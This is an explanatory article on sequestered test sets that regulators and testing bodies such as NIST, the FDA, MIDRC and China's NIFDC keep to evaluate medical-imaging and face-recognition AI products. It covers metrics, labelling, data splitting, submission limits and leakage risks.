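# Sequestered test sets held by regulators for certifying AI products

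## What a sequestered test set is and who keeps one

A sequestered test set is a collection of test cases that the developer of an AI product never sees. The cases may be chest X-rays, photographs of faces or written questions, and each has an answer that the testers treat as correct. The body that keeps the set (the holder) runs the product on the cases, compares its outputs with the answers and reports a score to the developer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has worked this way for years, and for its 2006 face recognition test it defined sequestered data as "data not previously seen by the researchers or developers". Medical-device bodies have adopted the idea for software that reads scans, and governments now keep private tests of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability.

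Test cases are held back because software can do well on the examples used to build it and still fail on new patients. Developers show the software a large set of examples, the training data, and adjust its internal settings until its answers fit. A good fit is weak evidence that the product works, since software that had only stored every training scan would get all of them right and be useless on the next patient. A more likely problem is that the software learns something incidental about the hospital that supplied the scans. If the sickest patients there were all scanned on one scanner, the software may have learned to recognise the scanner rather than the disease. Only new cases, the test data, can expose this, and ideally they come from somewhere else.

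Test cases stay fresh only while the product's developers have no access to them, so it matters who keeps them. A developer that holds its own test data chooses which hospitals supply it, decides when to run the test, and can run it again after a disappointing result. Together these choices can make the product look better than it is, even if each one is reasonable and nobody is dishonest. Dishonesty is also a concern. In Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), Patrick Grother of NIST called testing on sequestered images "the gold standard" because it "reduces the opportunities to cheat".

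### Reading a test result

Suppose a product reads scans for signs of a disease, and a holder runs it on 100 patients.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product flags the patient | 17 | 8 | 25 |
| Product does not flag the patient | 3 | 72 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sorting patients into the two disease columns requires a reference standard, the answer that counts as correct for each case. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including AI software, has published guidance on products that mark suspicious spots on radiology images. The FDA says the reference standard can be based on, among other things, a biopsy, a follow-up examination or the judgement of reviewing clinicians, and warns that the method used can affect the reported performance.

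Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients that the product flags, here 17 of 20, or 85%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients that it does not flag, here 72 of 80, or 90%. Most such products compute a score for each patient and flag everyone above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity, because the product flags more of the 20 diseased patients, but it lowers specificity, because the product also flags more of the 80 healthy ones.

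A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots that trade-off across every threshold, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number. The AUC is the fraction of all pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient in which the diseased patient has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. There are 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs here, so if the diseased patient scores higher in 1,440 of them and there are no ties, the AUC is 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

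All of these figures are uncertain, because another 100 patients would have given slightly different ones. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. For the sensitivity above, based on only 20 sick patients, a standard formula (Wilson's) gives a range of 64% to 95%. With 200 sick patients and the same 85% sensitivity, the range narrows to 79% to 89%. The FDA's guidance recommends reporting an interval with every performance measure. Intervals matter particularly for secret tests, because keeping a small test set secret doesn't make its results more precise.

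### Three uses of a test

Regulators use test results to help decide whether a product may go on sale. In the United States, most AI medical devices go through the 510(k) process, in which the developer shows, partly through test results, that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market (the predicate). The test cases therefore have to resemble the patients the product will be used on, and someone has to be accountable for the result.

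A test that informs buyers has no such power. NIST's face recognition tests are an example. Biometric Update's *NIST to launch ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test* says their purpose is to help US government and law enforcement agencies decide where and how best to deploy the technology. A police force can read the error rates and draw its own conclusion.

Researchers also use hidden test cases to compare methods, often in open competitions. The *MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge*, for instance, invited teams to predict the severity of COVID-19 from chest X-rays. A competition can rank methods well and still be a poor basis for a licence. *Practice toward standardized performance testing of computer-aided detection algorithms for pulmonary nodule* points out that a competition's training and test cases may come from the same dataset. A winning score may then partly reflect that dataset's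 peculiarities, and a regulator could not tell how much.

### Who keeps the cases

Four arrangements are in use or have had a trial run, and they differ in how far the cases are from the developer's reach.

| Who keeps the cases | Example | Can the developer reach them? | What the result is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, behind an internal barrier | The usual FDA case | The company can; its engineers should not | Evidence in the company's own application |
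| A public data collection | MIDRC, United States | No | Independent evidence that a developer can take to a regulator |
| A state laboratory | NIFDC, China | No | Third-party product testing, so far as a published demonstration |
| A standards agency | NIST, United States | No | Published error rates, with no power to license |

The FDA, in the first row, does not normally run AI devices on a secret test set of its own. Its page about product approval says that it reviews the results of companies' testing and "does not develop or test products itself". For the radiology products covered by its non-binding guidance, it recommends that the developer test on data "independent and sequestered" from the training data. "Sequestered" has a weaker meaning here than at NIST: the cases must be separate from those used to build the product, but they can sit on the same company's servers. If a company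 wants to reuse the cases, the FDA suggests a "firewall" between the company's assessment staff and its engineers.

FDA guidance recommends that companies submit the data behind their statistics, such as each patient's disease status and the size of each lesion, so reviewers can check the calculations. But reviewers still rely on the company to choose the cases and to report who had access to them.

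Rival products are also hard to compare. The FDA would like developers to test the new device and the predicate on the same cases, but concedes that this "may not always be possible" when the predicate belongs to another manufacturer. Two products for the same job can therefore reach the market with sensitivities measured on different patients, so a hospital choosing between them cannot fairly compare the figures.

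The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) offers American developers an outside test. The National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering funds it, the University of Chicago hosts it, and three professional societies in radiology and medical physics lead it. MIDRC began in August 2020 in response to COVID-19. *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* (Baughan, Whitney and colleagues, 2023) explains that about 80% of the images go into an open collection on which anyone can train, and the other 20% are withheld. MIDRC can draw a test for a particular task from the withheld images without giving users direct access to the cases.

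FDA staff co-wrote *MIDRC-MetricTree*, which gives "regulatory approval processes" as one purpose of the locked part. According to MIDRC's slides on the National Academies website, a developer brings a finished algorithm, MIDRC tests it on sequestered cases, and the result helps the product through regulation. The FDA still decides whether to clear the product.

China's National Institutes for Food and Drug Control (NIFDC) is a state laboratory that tests medical devices. Its staff, with a colleague from an eye hospital in Guangzhou, built a set of 6,327 retinal photographs to test software for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2023) ran five developers' algorithms on the set and reported the results in *Development and Application of a Standardized Testset*. The algorithms identified patients who needed referral with sensitivities between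 80% and 86% and specificities between 73% and 89%. Because all five ran on the same photographs, these differences came from the software rather than the patients.

The results by stage of disease were more informative than the totals. All five algorithms were weak on moderate retinopathy, missing between 25% and 36% of those photographs. The algorithm with the best overall accuracy wrongly flagged 44% of the mild cases for referral, while the other four flagged between 4% and 11%. The shared weakness on moderate retinopathy could hardly have been found if each company had tested privately on its own set of patients.

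Wang and colleagues present this as a technical demonstration, suitable for third-party laboratories that check whether products conform to standards. It was not a licensing test. According to *A decade of review in global regulation and research*, China's device regulator has separately required clinical trial data since 2015 for software that uses AI to diagnose or detect disease.

NIST is the most public of the four. Any company, university or research group can submit face recognition software, and NIST publishes every result under the developer's name, according to its *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021). The Chinese paper, by contrast, identifies its five algorithms only by number. The software need not be for sale or in use. A developer that quotes its result must add that NIST's results "do not constitute an endorsement". A product's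 rank in NIST's tables does not determine whether it can be sold. NIST has since split the programme in two and renamed it, but has not changed the procedures for taking part.

### What developer-run testing leaves unknown

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) provides the best evidence on the usual FDA arrangement. It reviews the public FDA record of all 903 AI-enabled devices on the agency's list at the end of August 2024, 877 of which had come through the 510(k) route. The record showed a clinical performance study at the time of clearance for 505 devices (55.9%), stated that there had been none for 218 (24.1%), and did not specify for 180 (19.9%).

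The study covers only public summaries, and the FDA may have seen material that it did not publish, so the 44% figure does not show that those devices went untested. Some products, such as software that generates work lists, may not need a clinical study. A device without a clinical study may still have been tested by computer alone on stored images. Under the FDA's radiology guidance, a developer whose device outperforms the predicate on the same cases may be able to skip the study with clinicians.

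The gaps are harder to justify for the 505 devices that did report a study. The public record included a specificity for 176 of them, an AUC for 82 and a sensitivity for 183, so an outsider could not find out what share of sick patients the other 322 miss. Only 145 devices had results by sex and 117 by age. About half had no stated study design, and 12 were tested in randomised trials. The reported performance figures were mostly high, above 0.80, but often lacked a clear description of the patients studied.

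The gaps may matter for safety, but the evidence is too weak to rely on. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, tracked recalls of the same 903 devices. Developers had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a clinical study, 7.8% of those without one, and 7.2% of those for which the information was missing. The raw difference is threefold, but it rests on only 43 recalls, and other differences between the devices account for some of it. For example, products that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, against 2.1% for software alone. After adjustment for such features, missing study information was associated with a recall hazard 1.39 times as high, with a plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference.

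Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and health-AI researcher, proposed a more direct remedy in testimony to the oversight committee of the US House of Representatives (*Obermeyer Written Testimony*, 2025). He urged the FDA to refocus its evaluations on measuring predictive performance in "representative, previously unseen data". An outside holder of a test set could do that and supply the missing sensitivities on a comparable basis.

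A sequestered test set would still leave a larger gap. It measures whether the product's answers are right, but a trial is needed to find out whether patients do better because a doctor saw those answers. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of 1,357 authorised devices to registered trials, and only three to an evaluation of outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital.

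### How a sequestered set can fail

Information about the test cases can get out even when the developer doesn't hold them, and this leakage can make the test unsound. Someone may copy the files, but the scores alone can reveal enough if a developer submits version after version and keeps whatever scored better. NIST limits how often a developer may submit, and *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) gives two reasons for the limit, the need to slow this kind of tuning and the cost of computing.

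A sequestered test set can become outdated even if it never leaks. Windecker and colleagues point to changes in the patient population and to new or updated imaging equipment, either of which can alter how a product performs. A test set frozen before such a change still produces precise scores, but for conditions that no longer exist. Locking up one fixed collection for ten years protects it well against leaks but is close to the worst policy for keeping it current.

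A test set can be unrepresentative from the start if its cases differ from the people and conditions the product will handle. The Chinese retina set came mostly from large, top-tier hospitals. No community clinic contributed, and few of the photographs were taken with the handheld cameras such clinics may well use, so a good score on the set is weak evidence of how well a product would work for screening in a village.

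Gaming means raising the score without making the product better in use, and a developer can do it without seeing the cases. A product that flags all 100 patients in the table above has a sensitivity of 100% but is worthless. A holder that ranked products on sensitivity alone would put it first.

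## Collecting, labelling and setting aside the cases

Before testing any product, the holder of a test set must choose the patients and decide whose reading of each scan counts as correct. These choices can change a product's score by as much as the gap between rival products' scores. NIFDC has published detailed accounts of how it made these choices for its diabetic eye disease and lung nodule test sets.

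### Choosing the cases

Wang and colleagues first wrote down the purpose of the eye disease set, which was to check whether software puts retinal photographs in the right category. They fixed seven categories. Five are stages of diabetic retinopathy: none visible, mild, moderate, severe, and proliferative, when new blood vessels grow on the retina. Patients at the moderate stage or beyond need referral to a specialist, so a product's score depends heavily on the line between mild and moderate. The remaining two are for other eye diseases and photographs too poor to grade.

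The finished set of 6,327 photographs includes 2,600 that show other diseases and 355 that are ungradable. It includes other diseases because screening software will be used on patients with glaucoma or a blocked retinal vein, whatever its developer intended. It includes ungradable photographs because poor images are common when clinics don't dilate the pupil. Wang and colleagues cite estimates that defects interfere with reading 3% to 30% of such images.

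The photographs came from the files of 11 hospitals in ten provinces and were taken with more than 13 types of camera. The hospitals removed patients' identities and sent the images without filtering or sharpening them. NIFDC then checked for ethical approval and discarded unreadable files and anything that could still identify a patient. It kept the rest on a local network, on servers separate from the products under test. Its labelling software could not export images, so the doctors who labelled them could not take copies.

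Old files only contain people who had a reason to be photographed. Without compulsory screening, people with mild retinopathy rarely are, and only 262 photographs in the set show that stage. The most accurate product wrongly flagged 116 of them, so its 44% error rate on mild cases comes from a small sample.

For the other set, NIFDC collected CT scans of 593 patients from 22 hospitals. The scans contain 6,109 lung nodules, about ten per patient. A lung nodule is a small, roughly round spot, at most 3 cm across, that can be an early sign of cancer. The nodule count makes the set look larger than it is, because nodules in one patient share a scanner, its settings and the same pair of lungs. Ten nodules from one person therefore provide less evidence about a product than ten from different people.

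### Who decides what a scan shows

For most of these labels, the reference standard is the opinion of doctors looking at the same images as the software, with no laboratory test to confirm it, so NIFDC chose the doctors carefully. For the eye set, it recruited publicly, required at least five years of clinical experience, and gave candidates an exam of 100 or 120 photographs (the paper gives both numbers). Of the 47 ophthalmologists who took it, 15 reached the pass mark of 80%. The nodule exam, in which candidates marked nodules on 20 CT scans, was stricter, and 39 of 185 passed.

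Most practising specialists failed the exam. Some may have misread cases, but doctors trained in different hospitals also draw the line between two stages of a disease in different places. An exam selects those who draw it where the examiners do. This makes the labels more consistent, which a test needs, but it can't show that the examiners' line is right.

The 15 ophthalmologists worked in five groups of three. Each photograph went to one group, whose members labelled it without seeing each other's answers. All three agreed on 3,694 photographs, two agreed on 2,356, and all three gave different answers on 277. Three senior readers, certified as image readers by the UK's National Health Service, then read every disputed photograph independently before discussing the cases and settling on a final label. They also checked a tenth of the unanimously labelled photographs. The other 3,325 went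 into the set without a senior reading.

It is hard to work out how often the senior readers overruled the group, because the figures Wang and colleagues report don't fit together. They report that the final label followed the minority reading for 26.81% of photographs and the majority reading for 16.02%, which would mean a simple majority vote was wrong more often than right when the group split. All three readers would then have been right on 55.41% of photographs, two on 16.02%, one on 26.81% and none on the remaining 1.76%, for an average accuracy of about 75%. But the paper also reports that the ophthalmologists' average accuracy against the final labels was 83%, which would require the majority to have been right in most of the disputes.

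The accuracy figure may use coarser categories. The discrepancy matters to anyone copying the method, because senior readers' time is expensive and a holder could save money by taking the majority vote instead of having them arbitrate. That would mislabel more than a quarter of the set if the minority figure is right, but much less of it if the accuracy figure is right.

### Measuring agreement

The plain percentage of cases on which two readers agree can be misleading when one answer is common. If 90% of scans are healthy, two people who label at random in those proportions will agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). Kappa corrects for this. With P for the observed agreement and C for the agreement that chance alone would produce,

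κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Cohen's kappa compares two sets of labels, and Fleiss's version extends the idea to a group of readers.

NIFDC's ophthalmologists had a Fleiss kappa of 0.75, which would roughly correspond to two of them agreeing on 81% of photographs. This estimate is based on the mix of categories in the finished set, since two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree on about 24%. The ophthalmologists had all passed the same exam, and doctors in general probably agree less.

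Each hospital sent labels with its photographs, made by one to three people who ranged from graduate student to associate professor and had no common training. Only 61.64% of these labels matched the final ones, and Cohen's kappa between the two sets was 0.52. There were seven categories, so many of the mismatches may not have affected whether the patient needed referral. Still, a developer who relies on the labels hospitals supply with their photographs may be working with labels of similar quality.

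MIDRC used a simpler procedure for its COVID-19 severity competition, the *MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge*, in which software scored each X-ray from 0 to 24. Its 22 volunteer radiologists qualified on ten practice cases. Three of them scored the extent and density of disease in each lung on every test X-ray, and the organisers took the median of each score, without arbitration.

Agreement between the three sets of readings ranged from 0.68 to 0.74, on a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The best algorithm's agreement with the reference standard was 0.885. The algorithm had an easier target, because the reference standard was the median of three readings, which varies less than a single reading, while the radiologists were compared with each other one at a time. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that the software reads X-rays better than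 radiologists do. A fair comparison would measure each radiologist against the median of several others.

For some questions, a laboratory test can replace readers' opinions. In an earlier MIDRC competition, entrants had to determine whether an X-ray came from a patient with COVID-19, and the reference answers came from PCR tests. This avoids disagreement between readers, but software can be marked wrong for calling an X-ray negative even though the image may show no sign of the disease. In the severity competition, where every patient had tested positive, 26% of the test X-rays had a reference score of zero, meaning that the lungs looked unaffected.

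### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have a disease and a product classifies every patient correctly. The labellers get 5% of each group wrong, so they mark 10 sick patients as healthy and 40 healthy patients as sick.

| | Labelled sick | Labelled healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Truly sick (product flags all) | 190 | 10 |
| Truly healthy (product flags none) | 40 | 760 |
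| Total | 230 | 770 |

The product is perfect, but it flags only 190 of the 230 patients labelled sick, so its measured sensitivity is 83%. Its measured specificity is 99% (760 of 770).

Labelling errors distort the results more when the disease is rare. With 20 sick patients in 1,000 and the same 5% error rate, the group labelled "sick" would contain 19 sick patients and 49 healthy ones. The perfect product's measured sensitivity would fall to 28%. This is one reason to be wary of testing screening software on a realistic sample with quickly made labels.

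Random label errors also make good and mediocre products look more alike. In the table's population, a product with a true sensitivity and specificity of 95% would have a measured sensitivity of 79%, and one with 90% for both would have a measured sensitivity of 76%. The real gap of five points shrinks to about three. Adding more patients would make the measured figures more precise but wouldn't correct them.

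All of this assumes that the product and the labellers make their mistakes independently, which may not be true. A product trained on labels from doctors who share the labellers' habits can learn those habits, and then label errors raise its score. If a product reproduced every label in the table, including the mistakes, it would score 100% while missing 10 sick patients and flagging 40 healthy ones. Whether label errors raise or lower a product's score therefore depends on where the developer got its training labels, which the holder often won't know.

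### How the categories changed the eye results

All five products that NIFDC tested on the eye set had to sort photographs into those that call for referral for diabetic retinopathy and those that don't. NIFDC counted other eye diseases and ungradable photographs as "don't refer". This choice is defensible, but it has a large effect on specificity. Wang and colleagues published results for each category, so readers can calculate the specificities on the 1,135 photographs with no retinopathy or only a mild form alone.

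| Product | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity as published | Specificity on no or mild retinopathy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 86% | 88% | 89% |
| 2 | 82% | 81% | 82% | 98% |
| 3 | 87% | 83% | 89% | 97% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| 5 | 77% | 85% | 73% | 92% |

Product 1 has the highest overall accuracy but the lowest specificity in the last column, where product 2 has the highest. Product 2's published figure is lower mainly because it flagged 20% of the photographs with other eye diseases and 56% of the ungradable ones.

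Some of those may not have been mistakes. A patient with glaucoma may well need an eye doctor, even if the software gave the wrong reason, and a clinic would presumably want to repeat an unreadable photograph before sending anyone home. But a product that can't tell diabetic retinopathy from other diseases doesn't do what it is labelled to do, and a test confined to clean cases would not have shown that.

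The sensitivity results are open to a similar doubt, because all the products were weaker on moderate retinopathy. They found between 93% and 99% of the severe and proliferative cases, and between 85% and 96% of each product's misses were moderate cases, just past the threshold for referral. To grade those photographs, a reader has to tell the tiny bulges in blood vessels that define mild disease from the small haemorrhages of moderate disease. The weakness could be real, but it could also partly reflect developers having trained their software on labels that put the threshold somewhere else.

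### When a mark counts as a find

Lung nodule software has to show where each nodule is, usually by drawing a box around it, and the box never matches the doctors' outline exactly. Someone has to decide how close is close enough. *Practice toward standardized performance testing of computer-aided detection algorithms for pulmonary nodule* compares three rules on the same outputs from ten products:

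- **Centre hit:** the centre of the product's box falls inside the true nodule on at least one slice of the scan.
- **Centre distance:** the centres of the product's box and the reference box are closer together than the nodule's average radius.
- **Area overlap:** the product's box covers more than half of the reference box.

Suppose a product draws a 6 by 6 mm box exactly in the middle of a nodule's 10 by 10 mm reference box. The nodule counts as found under both centre rules but as missed under area overlap, because the product's box covers only 36 of the 100 square millimetres. The miss then counts twice, as an undetected nodule and as a false alarm.

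NIFDC measured recall, which is sensitivity counted per nodule instead of per patient, and precision, the share of a product's marks that match a true nodule. These are the averages over the ten products:

| Rule | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Centre hit | 54.68% | 38.19% |
| Centre distance | 55.43% | 38.69% |
| Area overlap | 40.35% | 27.75% |

Switching the scoring rule from centre hit to area overlap lowered average recall by about 15 points on the same software and scans. One product lost 59% of its correct finds, while another did slightly better. A change of rule can therefore change how the products rank, and a published recall figure means little unless the rule is published with it.

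The right rule depends on the purpose. The NIFDC researchers suggest centre distance for robot-assisted surgery, which needs a nodule's position, and area overlap for radiotherapy, which also needs its extent. They acknowledge that they chose the thresholds by experience and that clinicians might want different ones. Their version of area overlap also doesn't penalise a box for being too big. A 30 mm box that takes in the whole nodule has 100% overlap, however much healthy lung it also contains.

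Even under the most generous rule, the products missed nearly half the nodules, a worse result than other studies had reported. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to other studies often drawing training and test cases from one collection. They also point to their stricter labelling, which may differ from what the developers used in training. Both explanations are plausible, and the study can't separate them. Drawing cases from one collection would have made the software look better than it was in earlier studies, while a difference in labelling would mean that part of the shortfall is a disagreement about what counts as a nodule.

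The breakdown by type is more useful to a developer than the average. Under the centre-hit rule, the products missed 59% of pure ground-glass nodules, which are so faint that blood vessels show through them, compared with 29% of part-solid and 27% of calcified nodules. They also missed half of the nodules on the pleura, the membrane around the lungs, although three of the ten products were designed only for nodules inside the lung.

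### Setting aside a fifth of the patients

NIFDC collected its cases separately from anything it expected developers to train on. But MIDRC has to fill both its open and sequestered collections from a single stream of hospital images. Baughan and colleagues describe how it divides each new batch.

MIDRC first looks for patients who are already in the collection. Their new scans go into the same part as their earlier ones, whether open or sequestered. Two scans of one person are far more alike than scans of two different people, so software trained on a patient's X-ray from Monday could do well on Thursday's because it had learned that particular chest.

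It then sorts the new patients into strata, which are groups with the same hospital, type of scan, COVID-19 status, race, age, sex and ethnicity. Within each stratum it randomly assigns about 80% of patients to the open part and about 20% to the sequestered part. A patient with several types of scan counts under whichever type is most common in the batch, and all of that patient's images go to the same part.

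To test the method, Baughan and colleagues took 5,000 patients from the open collection and ran 2,000 trials, splitting the patients once with strata and once without in each. They did not use the hospital to define strata, because the sample stood in for a delivery from one site. The remaining characteristics have 9, 7, 4, 3, 3 and 4 categories, which gives 9,072 possible strata. With more strata than patients, many were bound to be empty and others would hold a single person, for whom the method amounts to a random draw with odds of 80 to 20.

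Each group's error was the difference between its actual and target counts, as a percentage of the target. If the batch contains 500 Asian patients and 400 should go to the open part, an actual count of 390 is off by 2.5%. Stratified splitting came closer to the target than plain random splitting for nearly every group, including the 74 children and the 27 patients with MRI scans.

There was no significant improvement for the 17 American Indian or Alaska Native patients or the 15 Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander patients. With so few people spread over many strata, there is almost nothing to balance. A sequestered fifth would include, on average, three or four of the 17 patients in the first group, and a plain random split would include none about 2% of the time. Even with a balanced split, three or four patients are too few to support a separate result for the group, so more would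 have to be collected.

Stratifying the split has a modest benefit for larger groups. The share of women in the sequestered part varied between trials with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, compared with about 1.4 points that a standard formula gives for plain random splitting. With 5,000 patients, random splitting already balances large groups fairly well, and with 2,000 trials even a small improvement will be statistically significant. Keeping each patient on one side of the split probably protects the test more than stratifying does.

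Balancing the two parts also has a drawback. Because MIDRC splits each hospital's patients between them, both parts contain images from the same hospitals and scanners. A developer that trains on the open images is then tested on new patients from the same hospitals, and the NIFDC researchers suspect that this kind of overlap inflated the scores of earlier nodule software. A good score would be weaker evidence of how a product would perform at a hospital that never contributed to MIDRC. Baughan and colleagues plan to test each product on a sample suited to its task, rather than on the whole sequestered part, and sometimes to change the mix of patients deliberately to see whether performance holds up.

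### Standards for building a set

China now has a standard for the kind of dataset that Wang and colleagues built. *YY/T 1949-2024* (2024) covers photographs of diabetic retinopathy, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation of Sectoral Standard Artificial Intelligence Medical Device*, call it the country's first dataset standard for AI devices aimed at a specific disease. Hospitals, NIFDC, the device regulator's review centre and several companies drafted it. It took effect on 15 October 2025, according to the list of new device standards, *医疗器械行业标准信息表* (2024). It covers datasets used in development, production and quality control. Most of these belong to developers, so the standard applies as much to training data as to secret tests.

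The standard is also recommended, not compulsory. Anyone claiming to follow it must observe its rules for collecting data, which are in a normative annex. Its labelling procedure is in an informative annex and is only an example.

A more general standard, YY/T 1833.3-2022, covers labelling for all AI devices. Three NIFDC researchers explain it in Hao, Wang and Li (2023), *行业标准《人工智能医疗器械 质量要求和评价 第3部分》*. Whoever is responsible for the labels has to define each thing to be labelled unambiguously, document how they chose and trained the readers, and keep a record of who did what. The work should include checks that the readers' labels are accurate and repeatable, because their performance can drift. A person has to review any labels that software suggests. The Beijing drug regulator's draft guide for inspecting manufacturers, *北京市人工智能医疗器械生产质量管理规范检查指南*, adds that labellers, reviewers and arbitrators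 must be different people, so that nobody settles a dispute over their own reading.

The international counterpart is IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Quality Management of Datasets for Medical Artificial Intelligence* (IEEE 2801, 2022). It covers collecting, labelling, storing, updating and retiring a dataset, and NIFDC uses it to manage its nodule scans as a sequestered test set. IEEE (2023) lists the chair of the standard's working group as Hao Wang, which is also the name of the first author of both NIFDC studies.

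A standard of this kind can require holders to document their choices, but two holders could comply and still produce tests of very different difficulty because they used different hospitals and readers. Wang and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from measurement laboratories, which check one another by measuring the same sample and comparing results. For test sets, this could mean running the same products on both sets and investigating whenever the scores disagree.

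## Running a product on data its developer may not see

Once a test set is finished, either the developer must send its product to the holder or the holder must send the cases to the developer. Developers have reason to dislike sending out their software, since it might reach a rival. If the cases are sent instead, the holder can never be sure of getting back every copy of a photograph, so holders have reason to object too.

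NIST, NIFDC and MIDRC all run the product where the test cases are held, instead of sending the cases to its developer. In 2020 the US government tried both approaches with COVID-19 tests. It sent disguised virus samples to the makers of tests for current infection, and ran tests for past infection in its own laboratories.

### Sending software to NIST

NIST tests face recognition software on two tasks. In verification, or 1:1 matching, the software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. In identification, or 1:N matching, it searches a large collection of faces for one person. Developers anywhere in the world can take part for free.

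A developer starts by signing an agreement. NIST asks for the signed original on paper, with business cards attached, and rejects applications from generic email addresses. Grother and colleagues add that the organisation must have a "non-trivial web presence". These checks probably make it harder for a developer to get extra attempts by entering under several names.

The developer then wraps its software in a C++ interface that NIST publishes, so NIST's test program can call every product in the same way. *Still Face 1:1 Verification Concept, Evaluation Plan and API* (Grother and Ngan, 2017) asks for compiled code only. Without the source code, NIST can run the software but can't easily see how it works. The agreement also bars NIST from sharing the software without permission, or from using it for anything except the test and later corrections to it.

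Before submitting, the developer runs its software on a small validation package from NIST and includes the outputs with the submission. NIST repeats the run on its own machines and checks that the outputs match. This catches installation faults without using any of the secret photographs. The validation images needn't resemble the secret ones, and Grother and colleagues warn that they are no use for training or testing. If the outputs differ, the developer can fix the software or ask NIST to go ahead anyway.

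Finally, the developer encrypts the package, signs it digitally and sends NIST a download link. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) sets out this procedure for a test on video. The encryption protects the developer's software. NIST's photographs don't need it because they stay at NIST.

In a verification test, the software turns each photograph into a template, a compact numerical description of the face. It then compares two templates and scores their similarity. NIST knows which pairs show the same person and counts the mistakes. The 2017 plan required 90% of operations to meet time limits of one second to process a photograph and five milliseconds to compare two templates.

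While it runs, the software may use the computer's main memory and almost nothing else. It may not contact a server or open a network connection. If NIST detects an attempt to do either, it stops all of the developer's tests, deletes the developer's test reports and may disclose the violation.

The software also has to be stateless, meaning that it gives the same output for the same input whatever it has processed before. Otherwise it could adapt to NIST's photographs during the test and do better on the later ones. NIST's 2017 plan still included a training step of up to 12 hours for a set of 6,000 images. By 2019 NIST had banned software from adapting to any test data, on the grounds that customers almost always use face recognition products exactly as delivered.

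These rules leave few ways for a photograph to get out, but developers still receive some information. If the software crashes, NIST emails the developer whatever diagnostic information it has. Developers also know roughly what to expect, because NIST points them to public collections with samples of mugshots and press photographs. Scores are the largest remaining source of information, so NIST limits how often a developer can get a new score.

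### How often NIST allows another try

When the programme opened, a developer could make two initial submissions and then had to wait 120 days between submissions. Grother and Ngan's plan from September 2017 prints "120 days" and "three calendar months" side by side, apparently an old figure and its replacement. By November 2019 the wait was four calendar months. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), last updated in April 2025, also gives four months for both verification and identification. NIST reserves the right to change the limit at any time.

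A developer can therefore get about three new scores a year on each of these tests. The programme has no end date, so a developer could collect about 15 scores on each in five years.

The 2024 video test instead had two fixed rounds. Each developer could submit one algorithm in the first and up to two in the second. NIST sent out report cards from the first round on 1 July, the day the second opened, so developers had about two months to use the results to improve their software. The format limited each developer to three submissions but also let them adjust their software to the test.

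Developers must also qualify for the identification test. NIST (2019) required them to show high accuracy in verification first. In October 2026, NIST set a new accuracy threshold for newcomers (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*). Searching a large collection takes far more computing than comparing pairs, so it makes sense to screen out weak software early. Such an entry rule also means that the published identification results provide little information about the worst products on the market.

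### What NIST publishes

NIST reports error rates for each dataset as a whole, for particular groups of people and for particular types of image. It also reports speed, memory use and software size, and says it may report odd behaviour. Whenever a new product completes the test, NIST regenerates the reports so that readers can compare the product with others. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) covered a new set of verification test results in September 2026.

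A developer can withdraw without leaving a public record only until NIST receives its software. After that, NIST publishes the results, whatever they are. This matters as much as keeping the photographs secret, because if an outside laboratory reported only to the company, the company could hide a bad result.

NIST keeps the software, so when it acquires a new collection of photographs, it runs each developer's two most recent algorithms on them without asking for a new submission. It doesn't normally run the older ones. Grother and colleagues acknowledge that an old algorithm could therefore be missing from the main results pages even if it outperforms its successors.

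NIST's method works only if the developer can hand over a complete product that runs offline on NIST's Linux computers. This suits face recognition, where the core algorithm is self-contained software, but not products that rely on the developer's own servers. Makers of frontier models may also be unwilling to give anyone outside the company a copy of their models.

### Laboratory testing in China

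NIFDC's published tests of five eye-disease products were a demonstration, but the laboratory also tests products before registration, the approval a medical device needs before sale in China. Zhao, Cao and Chen (2021) describe this testing for their employer, Airdoc, in *NMPA premarket application experience for a computer-aided diagnostic software using fundus images*. The Shanghai company makes software that detects diabetic retinopathy, and in August 2020 it received China's first registration certificate for AI diagnostic software that reads retinal photographs.

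When Airdoc had a finished product in early 2018, no laboratory in China was equipped to test medical AI software, so the company worked with NIFDC on a database of retinal photographs. The database drew on the same number of hospitals and provinces as the set of 6,327 photographs, so it was probably that set or an early version of it. It was ready in the first half of 2018, and Airdoc received its test report later that year.

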